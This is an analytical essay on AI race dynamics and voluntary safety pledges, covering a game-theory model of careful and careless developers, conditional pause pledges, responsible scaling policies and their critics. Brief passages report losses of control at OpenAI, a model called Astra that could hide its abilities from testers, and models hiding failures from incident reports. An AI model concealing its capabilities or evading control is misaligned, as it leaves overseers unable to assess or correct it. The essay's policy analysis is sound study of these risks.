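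In one model, two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Careful developers pay for precautions, while careless ones skip them and move 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

The outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Two careless developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so they are jointly better off as long as the chance of losing everything is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. Above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%, carelessness is so dangerous that developers learn to be careful without any rules. Between 33% and 78%, developers face a dilemma in which they would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness still spreads.

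Han and colleagues then let developers promise one another to act safely. The promise takes effect only if both sides agree. If a developer signs and then cheats, its partner can slow the cheater's progress, but doing so also slows the partner somewhat. Developers that refuse to sign face no punishment.

Punishing developers that break their commitments works well when it slows them a lot and the punisher only a little. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers then sign, keep their commitments and punish cheats. In the upper part, developers that are careful without signing do best. But when punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, some developers sign and cheat. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, though halving the penalty makes developers less safe in the dilemma zone.

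The successful punishers are also careful only with a partner who has signed, and race against one who hasn't. This prevents leakage, because outsiders gain nothing from the signatories' restraint, but it means that two developers who fail to agree will both be careless.

The model assumes that a developer can see when its partner cheats, but outsiders often can't see when an AI company does. Signing a commitment in the model is voluntary, but breaking one carries a penalty, so these commitments are more like a framework under California's SB 53 than like the White House pledge.

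Han and colleagues also argue that punishing all careless developers, signatories or not, would stifle useful innovation when the risk is low. This conclusion applies poorly to catastrophic risks because the model includes only developers' gains and losses. A 30% chance of disaster can therefore count as low, though people outside the industry who would be harmed would be unlikely to consider it low.

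### Promises to pause if others do

Several AI companies have moved towards conditional pledges like those in the model, though without the punishment. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also supported the option of a pause that year, if competitors stopped too.

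On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours. Slower progress is a much weaker commitment than a pause, and they did not agree on how slow it should be.

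On December 6, Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as saying the chances of this are "very low", "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

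A condition of this kind removes most of the leakage, since nobody stops until the main competitors stop as well. But the pledge may never take effect. If five parties must all agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of a pause is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If one of the five has only a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance of a pause drops to 2%. Requiring fewer parties makes success more likely but lets some leakage back in. Treaty negotiators face the same choice when they decide how many ratifications to require.

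Amodei thinks democracies can slow down somewhat without China, but only by as much as their lead allows. If Raschka's 93 days is a fair measure of the lead, and Chinese developers keep advancing at the leaders' old speed, a complete American pause would use up the lead in about three months. Slowing by a quarter would use it up in about a year, because 93 divided by 0.25 is 372 days. The real lead could be quite different, since Raschka's figure covers only publicly available models.

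Governments could also start with easier agreements. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of agreement that Amodei proposed. He thinks the most feasible would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That may be true if both sides slow by the same amount, but each would need a way to measure the other's speed.

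Critics doubt Anthropic's and OpenAI's motives for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour or an election stunt.

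Sacks's challenge is partly unfair, because a company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still think that slowing alone would be useless or harmful. But a conditional pledge requires nothing of a company until others meet the condition, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. Steps that companies take alone are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though this slowed their research little, if at all.

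### Is the race a coordination problem?

Conditional pledges make the most sense if the race is a coordination problem, in which most developers would prefer that everyone slowed down but each keeps racing because it fears falling behind. A credible promise that the others will stop would remove that reason to race.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this is "not at all what's going on in AI". He thinks too many developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to take them. He expects a slowdown by Anthropic would even help its rivals recruit. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he thinks progress would slow only slightly, because others would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to advance more slowly, but believes leaving would do more harm than good.

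This argument is convenient for Anthropic and for Karnofsky, whose family has a large financial stake in the company. It could still be right. In the two-team race, whether holding back reduces the risk depends on the rival. If the rival doesn't believe in the danger and takes no precautions, a team that commits to complete safety never wins, and disaster is certain in the model. If the team takes a third of the full precautions instead, it wins 22% of the time and the risk falls to 93%, so competing is slightly safer than holding back. Against a rival that fears disaster and trusts the pledge, holding back cuts the risk from 50% to 12%.

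Karnofsky gave the interview 14 months before the heads of four leading American developers endorsed a slower pace. If they meant it, his description no longer fits the top of the American industry very well, though it may still fit developers elsewhere. Berkowitz writes that no one in China was having a similar change of heart.

So far, the companies' conduct has been only a weak test of Karnofsky's view. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pauses in 2026, as his view would predict, but those pauses were short and followed OpenAI's own security failures. A better test would be a longer slowdown by one company, announced in advance and open to inspection. Outsiders could then see whether its rivals slowed down, carried on or sped up.

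The dispute matters less for regulation than for voluntary pledges. Karnofsky also sees no way to make the risk really low unless governments require every developer to follow the same rules. If the race is a coordination problem, most developers should welcome such rules and mainly need assurance that others are following them. If he is right that some developers are unwilling, those developers will resist, and the rules will need penalties that outweigh the gains from racing.

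## Whether modest partial gains are worth pursuing

Karnofsky believes that only rules binding every developer can make the risk from AI really low, yet since 2023 he has put much of his effort into voluntary policies. He thinks a measure can be worth having even if it is far from enough. His position depends on four claims:

1. Risk falls gradually as safeguards improve.
2. Pledges produce some safeguards that would not exist otherwise.
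3. Partial measures do not block stronger ones, such as laws.
4. The costs and side effects of pledges are smaller than the gain.

Critics have objected to all four, and their objections are connected. For example, if a pledge delays a law, how much that matters depends on how gradually risk falls.

### Worth having, but not enough

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which promoted these policies, predicts that wide adoption of good ones would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, but that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain that risk.

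Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop the idea, thought that a very good policy, carried out effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. That could still leave a 1% chance of human extinction, and he accepted that people might reasonably object to calling this "responsible". He wanted the public to demand more safety than companies would volunteer, and thought a competent government would already be regulating. A global, enforced pause would reduce risk further, but he thought it was so hard to achieve that he didn't want it to be the only option.

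Karnofsky wrote that if everyone had shared his worries in 2023, the world would have paused AI development at once. He supported company policies as a compromise, because people who doubted the danger might still agree that certain test results would justify a pause.

By July 2025, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, he was putting more weight on safeguards that burden companies little. He argued that a company could accept a very small "safety tax" and get large benefits, and compared this to solar power, which needed subsidised research until it could compete on price. He also thought good safeguards would be worthwhile even if only some companies adopted them, because those companies' AI systems could still help to detect and counter a rogue system built elsewhere. In 2026 he described the goal as getting the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and he no longer wanted companies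 to promise that they would pause alone.

A critic who says only that voluntary pledges are insufficient therefore does not disagree with Christiano or Karnofsky. The more serious criticism is that the pledges achieve almost nothing or do harm.

### Does risk fall gradually?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks small improvements barely help when the chance of success is very low. His 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, illustrates this with a company that builds trading drones without taking security seriously. A security expert in the dialogue puts the odds against the drones being secure at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, more work might have raised it to 30%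 or even 80%.

The curve in the title comes from measuring progress in odds. Suppose that each step of improvement multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. If x is the number of steps above even odds, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives these results:

| Chance of success before | Chance after one step | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |
| 12% | 27% | 15 |
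| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 88% | 95% | 7 |

Yudkowsky's reasoning comes from computer security, where an attacker needs only one hole. If ten independent things must all go right and each has a 50% chance, the overall chance of success is 0.1%. Raising one of them to 90% lifts the overall chance only to 0.2%. If the other nine each had a 95% chance, raising the tenth from 50% to 90% would lift the overall chance from 32% to 57%.

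The same amount of progress can look like a triumph or a failure, depending on the starting point. Cutting a 10% risk of catastrophe to 1%, the tenfold reduction Christiano hoped for, takes about 2.4 steps in natural log-odds. For someone who starts with a 0.7% chance of success, the same gain would raise it to 7%, leaving a 93% chance of disaster.

Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the situation as a logistic curve on which only a dramatic improvement can prevent disaster. But he doesn't need to reject the curve to value small improvements. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put the chance of things going well at about 50%, even though he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so a small improvement there would raise the chance of a good outcome the most.

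He was optimistic partly because of how AI had developed. By mid-2025, researchers had spent about two and a half years studying models that were clever enough to misbehave in interesting ways but not to avoid getting caught. Some earlier writers had expected AI to go from the level of a dim person to that of Einstein almost at once. He expected a period when AI would roughly match human ability and fairly simple precautions would keep it useful. Even a few months of its work might then equal millions of person-years of safety research.

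Events in 2026 only partly supported this picture. OpenAI's losses of control caused no catastrophe and led it to tighten its controls, which is roughly how gradual learning should work. But the company learned of the worst incident from the victim, and Astra could hide its abilities from testers when told to. If stronger models are harder to catch, the useful period may be shorter than Karnofsky hopes.

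Even for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, a small step has value if more steps follow. Five steps raise the chance of success from 0.7% to 1.8%, then 4.7%, 12%, 27% and 50%. The last step adds 23 points, but that gain depends on the first four.

Nobody knows where we are on the curve, either. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of success is 0.7% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. That person should expect one step to add about 3.3 points, three times the gain if the chance were certain to be 0.7%. If the doubt is honest, averaging over both cases doesn't mean planning as if the hopeful one were true. Yudkowsky has rightly warned against such planning, because people who do it once tend to keep doing it until their plans have little to do with reality.

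Yudkowsky thinks small gains are worth making, though he doesn't expect them to save anyone. In a later essay about helping humanity "die with dignity", he measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Doubling a tiny chance adds one unit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to zero. On this scale, moving from 0.7% to 1.8% is worth about as much as moving from 50% to 73%. But he also wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the odds were near even, and was now trying a little less hard.

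### Would companies have done it anyway?

A pledge adds nothing if it only records what a company already planned to do, as some of the White House promises seem to have done. The best example of a pledge changing what a company did is Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse, which Karnofsky credits largely to the RSP. One outside critic argued in an online debate that such policies had been a poor use of effort, but his or her rough guess was still that the RSP was responsible for 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

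Karnofsky prefers cheap safeguards, which makes this objection harder to answer because companies are most likely to adopt those without a pledge. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made chatbots much more useful as well as better behaved, so companies hardly needed a pledge to adopt it.

His comparison with solar power suggests a better answer. A pledge could work like a subsidy, getting one company through the expensive early stage while its engineers reduce a safeguard's running costs and false alarms. Competitors could then copy the finished safeguard cheaply, as may have happened with Anthropic's classifiers.

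Even if this works for cheap safeguards, it may not work for expensive ones. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard RSPs "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and chip owners who fund frontier models expect profits, and could take their money to a less cautious developer. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's experience shows they were right, and cites chief scientist Jared Kaplan's explanation to TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

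Hermle and Leicht don't object to technical safety research at AI companies, since companies also want their products to be safe. Their disagreement with Karnofsky is narrower than it appears. They accept that companies will make cheap improvements but doubt that published policies will get them to make costly ones.

That would matter less if safeguards that demand little of developers were good enough, but Yudkowsky's dialogue gives reason to doubt that they are. Its security expert estimates that a secure version of a new system takes at least 50% longer or two years longer to build, whichever is less. Builders also can't add security at the end. If AI is similar, a careful developer would finish a one-year project six months late, which is about twice the 93-day lead that closed models had over the best open-weight model in December 2026. Karnofsky's best measures would then be easy to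 adopt mainly because they left out the most important work.

Karnofsky concedes that a company that makes a pledge only to look good will probably change little and drop the pledge when it starts to hurt the company. Pledges work mainly through employees who take them seriously, so pledges probably have the most effect at companies that were already careful. This is a serious limitation if the least careful developer determines the risk.

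He hopes that good practice will spread because outsiders can compare what companies publish. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors, announced a few weeks after Anthropic's with METR, fit his theory, but both companies were under so much pressure that OpenAI might well have made them anyway.

### Do weak pledges delay strong laws?

Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management at the nonprofit SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that these policies give false assurance. In other dangerous industries, managers first decide how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators require a reactor design with no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year. Anthropic instead started with lists of dangerous abilities and called some outcomes "unlikely", which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Campos feared that policymakers would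 overlook this difference and adopt a weak policy because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress.

A commenter posting as simeon_c wrote that policymakers tend not to go back and fix a bad rule if it looks good enough to the people who matter. He gave the example of Europe's irritating cookie banners, which had lasted seven years. He said nuclear and aviation safety had improved a great deal, but over decades and largely after accidents. He asked defenders of RSPs for an example, from any industry, of a framework that had improved substantially within five years.

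Hermle and Leicht objected to the starting point as well as the pace. They argued that legislators who turn company policies into law start from an outline of what the companies want, when they could start from scratch. Another critic, replying to Karnofsky in 2023, worried that governments would be interested in AI only briefly and would use that time on a weak measure that made them look responsible.

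Christiano said he would have significant reservations about responsible scaling policies (RSPs) if he thought they made regulation harder, but he expected them to help by showing lawmakers which precautions were practical. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (2023), called good RSPs "basically necessary as a first step". Karnofsky expected governments to treat industry practice as a minimum if political support for regulation was strong, but thought it might be the best anyone could get if support was weak.

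Both sides can cite the laws that followed. California's law took effect little more than two years after Anthropic published the first RSP, and it requires companies to have a similar kind of policy. So company policies supplied the model for legislation, as Christiano had hoped. Gallagher thinks legislators could pass something only by building on the industry's approach. But Karnofsky acknowledged in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. The companies still write most of their own rules, much as Hermle and Leicht feared.

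Nobody knows whether lawmakers would have done more without the pledges. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have made developers more directly liable for harm. Leading AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In March 2026, according to Gallagher, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. These episodes suggest that the realistic alternative to a weak law was often no law, though voluntary policies may still have made lawmakers complacent.

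Campos asked for an example of rapid improvement, and Illinois's law is a partial one. It passed in the year California's law took effect, and it goes further by requiring independent audits. But Illinois improved on another state's rules rather than its own, and the audits don't begin until 2028. The companies' own frameworks are a less encouraging example, because Zhu found that many existing commitments had been weakened, removed or moved.

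Companies could reduce the false assurance fairly easily. Campos wanted them to drop the word "responsible", state that their policies were insufficient, and point readers to the rules that would be sufficient. Anthropic kept the word, but the revision that dropped its pause pledge also included separate recommendations for the whole industry, which brought the company closer to Campos's proposal.

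### How much delay would make a pledge harmful?

Whether modest gains are worth pursuing depends on where we are on Yudkowsky's curve. Suppose a pledge is worth one step, a strong law is worth four, and the law has a 20% chance of passing if companies make no pledge. The table shows the overall chance of success under these invented numbers.

| Situation | If the chance of success starts at 0.7% | If it starts at 50% |
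|---|---|---|
| No pledge; law has a 20% chance | 5.9% | 60% |
| Pledge; law's chance rises to 30% | 16% | 81% |
| Pledge; law's chance stays at 20% | 11% | 78% |
| Pledge; law's chance falls to 10% | 6.6% | 76% |
| Pledge; law's chance falls to 5% | 4.2% | 74% |

Someone who puts the chance of success at 50% without a pledge or a law should want the pledge even if it removes any chance of the law, because the pledge alone raises the chance of success to 73%. For someone who starts from 0.7%, the pledge does harm if it cuts the law's chance of passing from 20% to less than about 8.5%. A pessimist therefore has much more reason than Karnofsky to worry that pledges delay laws. But the pessimist also gains a great deal if pledges make a strong law more likely, so to the pessimist a pledge's effect on legislation matters far more than its direct benefit.

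Pledges can also use up people's time. The critic who guessed that the RSP accounted for 15–20% of Anthropic's work thought that too many talented people had worked on testing models and refining company policies in 2024 and 2025, instead of explaining the danger to lawmakers and arguing for liability or limits on new data centres. A defender replied that testing for danger and adding safeguards to match had influenced both companies and laws, while proposals to slow AI down directly had made little progress. Neither could show what the same people would have achieved otherwise.

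### What do pledges cost?

People may become more cynical about a company that drops a pledge than about one that never made it, as some did about Anthropic. Seven months before the company dropped its pause pledge, Karnofsky warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that anyone who trusted an AI company because of one "ironclad commitment" was heading for disappointment. He advised people to judge a company on its whole record or not to trust any AI company at all. The advice was sound, but he was already pushing for the revision inside Anthropic, and most people who had read the company's policy would never have heard the interview.

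Because Anthropic had written its pledge down, critics could say exactly what the company had given up. Without a pledge there would have been no broken trust, but a company that promises nothing can lower its standards without anyone noticing.

Burdensome promises have other drawbacks. Karnofsky argues that a requirement that takes enormous work for a modest safety benefit will take up the time of the people best able to reduce risk. He adds that staff who think it unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and that some will turn against safety measures in general. These dangers are plausible, and he saw some of the pressures himself. But a company can make the same argument against almost any demanding safeguard, and outsiders will usually struggle to tell whether the benefit really is small.

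Leakage is mainly a problem for pauses. Christiano warned in 2023 that if only Western developers stopped large training runs, work might move to countries with laxer rules. Developers might also catch up faster after a pause, because chipmakers would have kept producing better hardware during it.

METR proposed exempting companies with reckless rivals from a pledge to pause, an exception Campos called the "white knight clause". He said it effectively killed the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. But a pledge without such a clause could hand the lead to careless rivals.

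Karnofsky proposes that companies promise less and deliver more of what they promise. That limits the downsides, and for small, practical safeguards the benefits probably outweigh them. The case is much weaker for pause pledges, which risk leakage and a loss of trust.

### What would change their minds?

Yudkowsky's pessimism would look less justified if safeguards developed for weaker models kept working on much stronger ones, and if losses of control became rarer even as companies got better at detecting them. Karnofsky would have reason to reconsider if each new generation of models defeated the safeguards built for the last one. Incident reports using a common definition would help show which was happening, though they would miss failures that the models hid.

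Hermle and Leicht expect companies to choose profit whenever it conflicts with their policies. They would struggle to explain a company that held back a valuable model for many months with no recent accident and no replacement nearly ready. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra isn't such a case, because a successor soon followed. If Anthropic weakened its protections against chemical and biological misuse now that it has no pause pledge, that would seriously undermine Karnofsky's case.

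The five-year period in Campos's October 2023 challenge ends in October 2028. If legislators have by then added demanding minimum standards to laws such as California's, without waiting for a disaster, he will have been too pessimistic about how quickly weak rules can improve. If they instead cite voluntary policies as a reason not to act, Christiano's own standard will justify significant reservations about having promoted RSPs.

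Karnofsky has also described when he would stop looking for incremental improvements. If he ran a company whose AI could do unlimited harm, and he saw concrete signs that it was inclined to, he would refuse to continue. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause was likely to persuade governments or other companies to act. He doesn't think any capability threshold could determine that decision, although he helped invent the policies built around such thresholds.
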